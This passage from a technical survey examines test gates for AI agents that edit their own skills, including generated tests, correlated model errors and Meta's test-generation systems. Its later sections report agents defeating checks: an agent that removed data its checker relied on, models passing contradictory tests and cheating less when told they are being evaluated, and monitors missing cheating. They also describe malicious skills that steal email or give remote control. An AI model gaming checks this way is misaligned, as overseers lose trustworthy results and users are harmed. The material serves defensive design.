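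Seeing correct code does help models find faults in other versions of a program. Given the task description and the correct program, the models detected 78 percent of the faulty programs, the highest rate in the table. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better at protecting mature code than at checking new code. For an edited skill, the test writer could see the old version instead of the new one, since the old version already handles many requests correctly. That would have helped with the refund edit, because the old skill still contained the paragraph on eligibility. The shop would still need a separate test for restocking fees. Showing the old version also fits the finding that repaired skills regressed more often when the test writer saw the edited version.

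When the code is correct, whether a model writes better tests from the code or from a description can depend on the model. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on correct programs and found 151 errors in the test suites. GPT-4o accounted for 10 percent of those errors when it worked from the code and 6 percent when it worked from the description. Amazon Q accounted for 19 percent from the code and 28 percent from the description. A team therefore can't assume that hiding the code will reduce false alarms for every model.

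### A model's own code and other models' code

Huang and colleagues found that models were misled less by their own faulty code than by faulty code from other sources, which suggests that models are not especially likely to trust their own mistakes. For each model, they measured how much the share of correct tests fell when they replaced a correct program with a faulty one. The share fell by an average of 17.1 points with programs from other sources and by 8.5 points with the model's own programs.

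The size of this difference is uncertain because results for the small open models vary widely. On one benchmark, CodeLlama's tests were 42 points *more* accurate when it was given its own faulty program than when it was given its own correct one. The six commercial models lost an average of 20.3 points with other programs and 13.1 with their own, so for them the reduction is closer to a third than a half. On one of the three benchmarks, these six models lost slightly more with their own code.

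The comparison also measures only the extra harm from seeing a faulty program. A model that misunderstands a task may write wrong tests whichever program it sees, in which case the extra harm would be small. So the result is good evidence that models don't give their own code special trust, but it doesn't show that they test it well.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests is therefore useful whichever model wrote the code. A different model that reads faulty code may be misled at least as much as the model that wrote it, so using a different model to write the tests is no substitute for hiding the code.

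### Using a different model to write the tests

Yi and colleagues tested what happens when two parts of a gate share a model. They paired each of five models that ran the skills with each of five models that wrote the tests, for 25 combinations. Every combination received the same proposed edits. The table shows CPI, the sum of the scores on old and new tasks.

| Model running the skills | Same model writes the tests | Another model writes the tests |
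|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 115.2 | 116.9 to 119.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 115.8 | 117.6 to 119.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 114.7 | 116.8 to 118.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 114.1 | 116.6 to 118.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 115.0 | 116.7 to 119.0 |

Using the same model to write both the code and the tests gave the lowest score in all five rows, by an average of 3 points. If the choice of test writer made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. Weak test writers can't explain the pattern, because each of the five also did worst when testing its own code.

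Even when the same model ran the skills and wrote the tests, a gate was much better than no gate. With GPT-5.1 running the skills, CPI was 110.0 without a gate. Tests from GPT-5.1 itself raised it by 5.2 points, and tests from the other models raised it by 6.9 to 9.9 points, with the largest gain from Claude Opus 4.7.

Yi and colleagues suggest that a model tends to write tests for behaviour it already gets right. If GPT-5.1 rarely forgets to check a purchase date, it may not test for that, and if it often overlooks who owns an order, it may leave that out of its tests too. They didn't compare the content of the tests to confirm this.

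This experiment doesn't directly test the argument at the start of this section, because it changes the model that runs the skill and not the model that writes the edit. To measure the effect of having one model write both the edit and the tests, Yi and colleagues would have to vary the editing model while keeping the test-writing model and the model that runs the skill fixed. Until someone does so, the safest choice is a test writer that differs from both the editing model and the model that runs the skill.

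Mixing models also helps when they judge results. The table compares several groups of judges on the 600 labelled edits from the audit.

| Judges | F1 | Good edits blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one vote | 0.83 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one vote | 0.85 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, five votes | 0.86 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, five votes | 0.87 | 10% |
| Mixed panel, five votes | 0.90 | 8% |

The mixed panel has two votes from GPT-5.1, two from Claude Opus 4.7 and one from Llama 3.1. Its F1 is about 0.06 higher than the average for a single vote. Taking five votes from one model provides about 0.025 of that gain, and mixing models provides the remaining 0.035. The gain from mixing is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02 for single-model panels.

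The gain from repeating one model's vote is surprising, because the judges ran at temperature zero and should have given nearly the same verdict each time. The verdicts on a few borderline cases may have changed between votes.

### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs, on the assumption that separate authors make separate mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without contact with each other. When Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

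Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, including ones that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. On 429 of the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

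Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification required programs to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the first circle is very large, while the second is only as wide as the distance between the two outer points. A test writer with the same misunderstanding would calculate the wrong expected result even without seeing the program.

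Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures on the million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one. A second or third model is therefore worth having, but it provides far less protection than it would if the models failed independently.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied shared failures on a wider range of tasks, using 12 models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. If failures were independent, two programs that fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of the same *T* tests would share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail six of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures. About two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more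 failures than this formula predicts.

They also let groups of programs vote and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible improvement, same model | Share of the possible improvement, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Using different models was clearly better than asking one model several times, but it gave less than half the improvement that independent mistakes would have allowed. Adding two more programs didn't raise that share. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a model to act as a sceptical tester may not make its mistakes any more independent.

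The overlap was greatest on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest allowed input (for example, day 30 of a refund window). Regression tests most need to cover these cases, since ordinary use is less likely to reveal them.

### When several models agree on a wrong answer

A gate could ask several models for the expected result of a test and use the majority answer. This works badly if the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about 14 percent the vote was wrong even though some model was right.

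*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some wrong answers to science questions and gave them with high confidence. A gate therefore can't rely on confidence to identify shared mistakes. The comparison covered only 46 questions, which is too few to reliably estimate how common these mistakes are.

It is less clear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. The questions that strong models still miss may also contain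 a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Disagreement between models may be more useful to a gate than agreement. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 907 pairs of programs came from different agents. In 749 pairs, at least one program never failed, so comparing the outputs would have revealed every failure of the other. In the remaining 158, both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of these they failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing their outputs would have revealed nothing.

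If one model predicts a refund on day 30 and another doesn't, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. The gate shouldn't settle it by a vote, but can send the question to someone who knows the policy and store the answer as a permanent test. The shop's staff would then have to check only the disputed cases and a sample of the cases where the models agree, since models that agree can be making the same mistake.

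## Meta: generated tests for changes to production code

Meta uses models to write tests for systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. Its engineers review the tests or answer questions about them, so the published results show how often people who know the code find a generated test useful.

Meta's first such system was TestGen-LLM, which writes tests for lines of code that no existing test runs. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) reports that the system submits a test for human review only if the test is guaranteed to improve on the existing code base, which in practice means that it compiles, passes on the current code and raises line coverage. A test can raise line coverage without being able to detect a fault, so Meta's next system started from faults.

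### Writing a test for a planted fault

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH. It starts from a written concern, which in the published trial was a past privacy fault, and works as follows:

1. A model writes a faulty version of some code, with a bug similar to the past one.
2. The system runs the existing tests on the faulty version. It continues only if they all pass, because then no existing test catches the bug.
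3. The model discards versions that it thinks behave exactly like the original.
4. The model sees both versions and writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty one.
5. The system runs the test on both versions to confirm this, and sends it to an engineer.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes. It produced 9,095 faulty versions that compiled and passed the existing tests, and the model classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original. ACH then produced 571 tests from these. Nearly half (277) ran no new lines, so a line-coverage filter would have discarded them, even though each one caught a fault that no other test did.

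Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73 percent. They judged only 36 percent of the tests they rated to be possibly or definitely about privacy, but accepted many of the others because those covered an awkward special case or untested code. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 percent and WhatsApp's 55 percent, which Foster and colleagues attribute to differences in team culture. The acceptance rate therefore measures whether engineers want a test. Foster and colleagues didn't track how many of the tests later caught a real regression.

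In a sample of 381 supposedly faulty versions, 93 differed from the original only in an added comment. One such comment described a bug that skipped a check on inactive users, but the code still made the check. These comments misled the model used to discard harmless versions, and it recognised fewer than half of those versions. Stripping out the added comments and removing identical copies raised the share it recognised to 96 percent. Comments can be stripped from code because the computer ignores them, but a gate for skills can't remove text this way, since any sentence in a skill may affect what the agent does.

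The rest of the method suits skills well. A gate could copy the refund skill, delete the rule about checking who owns an order, and ask a model to write a request that the two versions handle differently. Repeating this would give every rule its own test before anyone proposed an edit.

### Hardening tests and catching tests

TestGen-LLM and ACH both write what *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* calls hardening tests, which pass on the current code and guard against later changes. A catching test fails on a newly proposed change, so that whoever proposed it can fix it before release. A hardening test becomes a catching test when a later change makes it fail.

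Systems that write hardening tests discard any test that fails on the current code, because the suite is supposed to pass. This includes tests that fail because the current code is wrong. With the faulty refund function from the previous section, the system would discard the correct test for day 30 and keep the wrong one.

Repairing a failing test can have the same effect. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its system, MUTGEN, repaired about half of the tests that initially failed. It also reports that MUTGEN's tests caught about 89 percent of planted faults on two sets of Java exercises. Repair is safe if the program is correct and the test is wrong. On the faulty refund function, repair could turn the correct test into the wrong one.

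Running each test on both the old and new versions gives more information than running it on the new version alone. The table adapts the advice in *Harden and Catch* to the refund skill.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Example | Suggested action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | An ordinary return gets a full refund | Keep the test | It may protect an old mistake |
| Pass | Fail | A late purchase goes to a human | Report the failure | The change may be intended |
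| Fail | Pass | An item with a 10% fee gets €180 | Keep the test | It may protect a new mistake |
| Fail | Fail | A return on day 30 gets a refund | Discard the test | It may have found a real fault |

The last row recommends discarding tests that fail on both versions, even though a few of them are good. Such tests are usually bad, and nobody can pick out the good ones without another source for the right answer. Self-Regression-Test also discards new checks that the current skill fails. A shop with a written refund policy could look for good tests among the discarded ones by comparing them with the policy.

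*Harden and Catch* also suggests looking for faults in existing code by deleting a piece of it, proposing it again as if it were new, and generating catching tests for it. The system has to infer what the code should do from comments, documents and past changes. A team could do the same with a skill, one section at a time.

### Tests that should fail on a faulty change

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use that generates catching tests. Each night, the system uses two methods to write tests for the previous day's code changes that another model has flagged as risky.

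The simpler method treats every change as a bug and looks for a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. The other method first infers the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code. A model lists mistakes someone might make while pursuing that purpose, and writes a faulty version of the old code for each one. It then writes tests that catch these faulty versions, and the system runs the tests on the real change. For the refund edit, one listed mistake might be that the agent applies the fee but no longer checks the refund window.

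Becker and colleagues compared these methods with Meta's older ones. A "catch" in the table is a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new, whether or not the new code is wrong.

| Method | Tests | Catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests left over from ACH | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | – |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
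| TestGen-LLM, must raise line coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | – |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treat the change as a bug | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Infer the purpose and likely mistakes | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

The study's headline result, that methods that look at the change produce four times as many catches as hardening methods, holds only for hardening tests that had to raise coverage or kill a mutant. The advantage over TestGen-LLM's unrestricted tests is about twofold. Treating the change as a bug found a catch for hardly more changes than TestGen-LLM did (4.0 against 3.6 percent), but inferring the change's purpose found catches for about twice as many changes as any other method, with fewer tests per change.

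Most of the tests these methods generate pass on the new code, and a team can keep those as hardening tests. In one month, the two new methods generated 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed.

### Sorting real faults from false alarms

Most catches are false alarms, because either the test is badly written or the engineer meant to change the behaviour. Meta used two kinds of filter on catches before a person looked at them.

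The first is a set of fixed rules. Some mark a failure as a likely false alarm, for example if the test program crashed or if the test requires a function to run an exact number of times. Others mark a failure as a likely fault, for example if an engineer described the change as a tidy-up that shouldn't affect behaviour, but the behaviour changed.

The second filter is a panel of three models. Each receives the test, the record of its failure, the code change and its inferred purpose, and rates how likely the failure is to reveal an unexpected bug. On 600 catches that engineers had also examined, discarding those with the lowest scores cut the human workload by about 70 percent. More than 98 percent of the discarded catches were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nearly all catches were false alarms. They believe the filter lost no real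 faults.

The evidence that the filters detect real faults is mixed. Becker and colleagues compared scores for changes that reviewers accepted with scores for changes that were abandoned, reverted or sent back. The difference was significant in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for tests from the simpler method, but in only one of six for tests based on the inferred purpose. The rules and the models also agreed barely more often than chance. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that the filters complement each other, but low agreement would also occur if some of them were mostly noise.

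After filtering, people chose the most promising catches and contacted 41 engineers in September and October 2025. Eight engineers (19.5 percent) confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in production. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 34 percent. This rate applies only to catches that passed the filters and that people then chose. The study provides no way to estimate how many faults the system missed.

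*Harden and Catch* had proposed aiming for at least four real faults per false alarm. Meta got roughly four false alarms per real fault, but engineers still found this acceptable because they could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. The team described the change in behaviour and asked whether the engineer expected it, instead of sending a failing test to debug. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken under three hours in total, which is little time for stopping four serious failures, although choosing the catches took additional time.

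A gate for skills could present the same kind of question, such as "The agent used to send late refund requests to a human and now pays them. Is that intended?" A shop manager can answer that much more easily than they can interpret a failing test or an edited skill file.

### Comparing a change with its stated purpose

A regression test treats old behaviour as correct, but most edits are supposed to change something. *Harden and Catch* gives the example of a code change titled "add location details to lookup query". A test that expects the location to be empty passes before the change and fails after it, and the title is enough to show that the failure is a false alarm.

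Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, built a system called Testora around this idea. It checks pull requests, which are proposed code changes that come with a title, a description and often a discussion. A model writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed code, and Testora runs them on the old and new versions. If the outputs differ, it repeats the run to rule out chance, and then asks a model five questions:

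- Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of formatting or wording?
- Could it come from randomness?
- Does the test use only functions meant for outside users?
- Are the test's inputs allowed?
- Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a problem only if all five answers indicate a problem. One pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was meant to let a function accept more kinds of data, but it also changed the function's result on the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora correctly reported this. Another pull request was meant to make a function more precise and changed its result only in the last decimal places. Testora correctly did not report that change.

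Across four Python projects, Testora found 19 regressions that developers had missed. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and the developers confirmed ten. Testora also found 11 changes that fixed a bug by accident, so a gate that rejected every unintended change would reject some useful ones.

Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand to measure the model's judgement, and 25 of them were unintended. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for GPT-4o mini, the default model.

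| Questions asked | Unintended changes found, out of 25 | False alarms, out of 139 intended changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the change was intended | About 23 | About 72 |
| All five | 15 | About 11 |

Asking five questions instead of one removed most of the false alarms, but the model then missed ten unintended changes instead of two. Pradel prefers the five questions because they balance these two kinds of error better. For a refund skill, the single question may be the better choice if a person can answer the alerts. About one in four of the single question's alerts was right, slightly more than the share that Meta's engineers tolerated.

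CLEVEREST, the system in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), instead uses the stated purpose of a change to generate inputs likely to expose a bug. It gives a model the changed lines and the developer's message about them, and asks for an input. For example, if the message mentions decimal numbers in a JavaScript interpreter, the model writes a JavaScript program with decimal numbers. CLEVEREST runs the input on the code from before and after the change, tells the model what happened, and lets it try up to five times.

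CLEVEREST uses the purpose only to choose inputs. Its oracle is a tool that detects memory errors, which doesn't show whether a change in ordinary output was intended. On 36 changes that had each introduced a known bug, its inputs reached the changed code in 31 cases and changed the output in 20, but triggered the bug in only seven. Testora's check for intent would be a natural next step for the 13 cases where the output changed but the bug wasn't triggered.

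The wording of the message strongly affected the results. In a separate experiment on 36 changes that fixed bugs, the model saw only the message. Liu and colleagues added an average of 17 words to the 29 messages that had not reliably led the model to the bug, which improved the results for 17 of those messages. They also shortened 22 of the original messages by removing key details, usually just a couple of words, and the results got worse for half of them. The added words came from bug reports, which don't yet exist for a bug that a change has just introduced. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can do little with a message like "fix #7252", which gives only the number of a bug report.

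*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes ORION, a system that uses the purpose of the change earlier. Before writing any tests, a model lists which behaviours the change should preserve and which it should alter. For the refund edit, the first list would include the checks on ownership and purchase date, and the second would contain only the refund for items with a fee. Writing the lists first makes it harder to explain away a failure later, provided the model doesn't copy them from the edited skill.

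### What carries over to agent skills

Agents that edit their own skills usually have a record of the reason for each edit, but the model that wrote the edit may also write its description. If it describes the refund edit as "apply restocking fees and simplify the instructions", a judge could accept the missing eligibility checks as part of the simplification. The original complaint is a safer guide because it doesn't suggest that the shop wants to start paying late claims.

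Meta could also ask the engineer who had made the change, usually within a day. A model that edited a skill would only repeat its own view of the edit, so the question has to go to someone who knows the policy. In a library that many users share, it may not be clear who that is. Meta's practice of testing only risky changes would help. A shop could ask its staff about edits to skills that move money and rely on the gate for the rest.

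Another difference is that ACH looks for faults that a large existing test suite has missed, while most skills, like those that Lin and colleagues examined, have no test suite. Generated tests for skills should therefore find easier faults at first than Meta's did, but when they miss a fault, there are fewer other tests to catch it.

The comparison between versions is the hardest part to transfer. Ordinary code mostly gives the same output each time, so a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one nearly always reveals a real difference. Meta's best method produced catches from 6.4 percent of its tests. The agent in the AgentDevel example, which is right 90 percent of the time, would produce catches from 9 percent by chance alone, so a gate would have to rerun failed tests before reporting them.

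Scripts in a skill folder avoid most of this problem. A team could use Meta's methods on them almost unchanged, and would benefit from moving exact rules, such as the fee calculation and the refund window, from the instructions into scripts.

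## Edits that pass the tests and still do harm

One more well-chosen test would have caught most of the faulty edits described so far. But some harmful edits pass no matter how many similar tests a gate runs, because they don't fail on any input a test writer would choose. Such an edit may satisfy the tests without doing the work they are supposed to measure, or it may do the work correctly and also do something unsafe that no test checks.

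### An agent that defeated a check on its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code while the underlying model stays the same. In each round, the system picks an existing version of the agent, which reads the logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the new version on coding tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. The gain seems mostly real, because the best agent also scored 28.9 percent on a benchmark it had never used, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent.

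The benchmark is a looser filter than the gates in earlier sections. The system keeps every version that still runs and can still edit code. A higher score only makes a version more likely to be the starting point for later changes. Keeping the weaker versions helped, because the best agent descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents. A shared skill library that did the same would also give users the weaker versions.

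In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to correct a fault in the agent. Its model's output sometimes described tool runs that had never happened, and a checking program gave each new version up to 2 points for preventing this. One version earned 1.67 points by reducing the fault. Another earned the full 2 points without fixing the fault, by removing information that the checking program relied on. A gate that used only the score would have saved this second version.

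The agent couldn't read the checking program, and its instructions told it to leave that information alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent cheated more often when it could read the program, but they give no counts. Hiding the program was not enough because the check still relied on a record that the agent's code produced. A gate for the refund skill would have the same weakness if it took the refund amount from the agent's final message. It should take the amount from the payment system, which an edit to the skill can't change.

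A check can also reward the wrong behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered past cases and their customer ratings. The agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings, and its share of unsafe answers rose abruptly. The agent stored this lesson as a memory rather than in a skill, but a gate that used customer ratings as its oracle would approve an edited refund skill that behaved the same way.

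### How often models cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by altering tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a test might expect the answer 3 when the task description implies 2. The researchers told the models to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of 349 SWE-bench tasks with one altered result each, and 2.9 percent of 103 shorter programming problems.

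The experiment resembles a gate with a wrong test. If a stored test expects a refund of €200 but the policy sets it at €180, the editing model can report the conflict or find a way to pass the test. In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, the repair step found a way to pass by restoring old bugs.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For current models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table shows seven of the 20 models. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

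| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition includes defeating a test and also crossing a boundary to reach a goal, as when an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The choice of editing model clearly matters, but even the lowest rate is a problem for a library that receives many edits. If an editing model cheated on 0.8 percent of its edits, the chance of at least one such edit in 100 would be 55 percent.

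A gate also increases the share of cheating edits among those saved, because they pass while many honest attempts fail. If eight of every 100 edits cheat and pass, and half of the other 92 pass, the gate saves 54 edits, of which eight (15 percent) are cheats. Gray Swan didn't test edits to skills, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

The measured rates depend on the tasks. Gray Swan found the same rate, 4.1 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On a different set of tasks, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5. The rates may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model that reads the records may miss some cases.

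Some models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by describing the environment as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds, an agent could use a skill properly during the gate's tests and take shortcuts afterwards. Test requests should therefore look like ordinary ones, and SkillClaw's practice of replaying real tasks in users' own environments helps with this.

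### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

In Self-Regression-Test, a frozen suite reduced regressions among repaired edits, but a suite stays frozen only if the editing model can't write to it. Zhong and colleagues gave models read-only access to the tests. The models did as well on the original tasks as with full access, and they could no longer cheat by changing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way. Models that used other methods could still cheat.

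Completely hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. Part of this drop comes from the experiment's design, because a model is unlikely to satisfy a contradictory test it can't see. Even so, hidden tests remove much of the opportunity to cheat, since an editing model can't tailor a skill to a test it has never read.

But hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. CoEvoSkills scored much lower without its verifier, which suggests that an editing model needs information about what went wrong to repair it. A gate can use both kinds of test, with visible ones to guide repairs and hidden ones for the final decision. It would have to replace the hidden tests from time to time, because each rejection reveals something about them to the editing model.

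A separate process should run the tests, collect the results and save the edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine had part of this protection, because the agent worked in an isolated environment with time limits and couldn't edit the code that chose which versions to develop further. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents improve that code as well, which would remove the protection. They didn't compare their design with one in which the agent could edit everything, so the case for a separate process rests mainly on reasoning and the one example of cheating.

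Giving the editing model an honest alternative also helps. Zhong and colleagues tried stricter instructions telling models to stop and explain when a test was wrong. Separately, they let a model end the task by asking for a person. The table shows how often models passed the impossible tests before and after each change.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
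| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for human help worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered scores on the original tasks. It would still be useful in a gate's repair step, where agents are usually told to make every test pass. By contrast, letting models resubmit after a failure raised their average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised their cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

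A second model can also read the record of an edit and look for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such monitors detected 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a model's claim that it had kept a wrong result for compatibility with older software. A monitor is therefore a useful extra check but can't replace protected tests.

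### Tools that work and are also unsafe

An edit can also do harm when nobody is trying to cheat. Shao and colleagues studied agents that write a small program during one task and reuse it in a later one, much as an agent reuses the scripts in a skill folder. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a known type of security weakness. In one pair, the agent had to unpack an archive into a folder, then unpack another archive that might contain a file path leading outside the folder. A program that handles the first archive correctly may overwrite other files when it unpacks the second.

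The table shows how often eight models did something unsafe in the second task.

| Cause | Lowest rate | Average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved tool was unsafe | 24% | 34.5% | 48% |
| The tool was safe, but the agent used it unsafely | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| Either cause | 56% | 65.5% | 76% |

The study's introduction gives an unsafe rate of more than 76 percent, but the detailed results show 76 percent as the highest rate for any single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the runs and also had the lowest unsafe rate, so it may have judged its own runs leniently, though it beat the next best models by only one case out of 25. Because the tasks targeted known weaknesses, the 65.5 percent rate doesn't estimate how often agents write unsafe tools in ordinary use. It is still good evidence that a tool can work on the task it was written for and be unsafe on the next one.

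Nearly half of the unsafe outcomes involved a safe tool. A perfect check of each tool before saving would have missed these, because the agent made the mistake later, by using the tool without a necessary precaution. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could identify patients. The tool's behavior hadn't changed, so a regression test would pass.

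### Malicious skills in public registries

Some skills are deliberately harmful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. One was presented as a calculator but also gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Another handled email and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. A single group produced more than half of the 157, mostly by imitating well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

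*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) documents 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, including some that installed malware or stole data. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 had not been disclosed before and came from three registries that already scanned for such threats.

An agent that searches the web while writing its own skills, as OpenSkill's does, may copy outside material into an edit, including malicious code. Shao and colleagues tested this risk by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and having agents turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the most cautious refused only 7.3 percent of the 371 copies.

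### Why functional tests miss this behaviour

The malicious calculator would pass a test of its answers, because it could return the right sum while connecting to the attacker. It would also pass a regression test, since the skill would still do everything it did before. A trace check might show that the agent ran the calculator's script, but not which connections the script opened. To detect them, the gate would have to monitor network traffic and file access during the test.

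Monitoring helps only if the harmful behaviour occurs during the test. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, using three to five requests per skill and a limit of 60 seconds. They then examined a sample of 413 from the 4,130 skills they had not confirmed as malicious. In 93 percent of the sample, they found triggers that had not fired within the time limit, though they don't say how many of the triggers were malicious. Another 1.9 percent were attacks that needed more than one session. If that share holds for all 4,130, the test runs missed about 80 such attacks, about half the number of skills confirmed as malicious.

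Adding more ordinary test requests would hardly help catch a trigger that depends on a particular date, user or file, because test writers work from the skill's purpose or its past runs, which contain no hint of the trigger. For the refund skill, the writer can list the refunds the agent should make, but not every other action a script might take. A gate therefore also needs checks that restrict or inspect what a skill can do beyond its job.

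### Security checks beside the gate

Permission limits restrict what a skill can do even if nobody has noticed a fault in it. Liu and colleagues found that skills usually run with all the privileges of the user who installed them. A shop could instead limit the refund skill to the order database and payment tool, and block every other network address. Of the 157 malicious skills, 118 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. The block would prevent this unless the code came from an approved address. Limits are most valuable for irreversible actions, where Yi and colleagues' gate missed nearly half of the planted faults.

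But limiting a skill's permissions can't prevent harm that uses a permission the skill needs. The malicious email skill needed permission to send email, and the refund skill needs permission to pay, so it could still send a refund to the wrong customer. An edit also shouldn't be able to widen a skill's permissions by itself. If an edit would give the refund skill access to a new address or tool, the gate can hold the edit until a person approves it.

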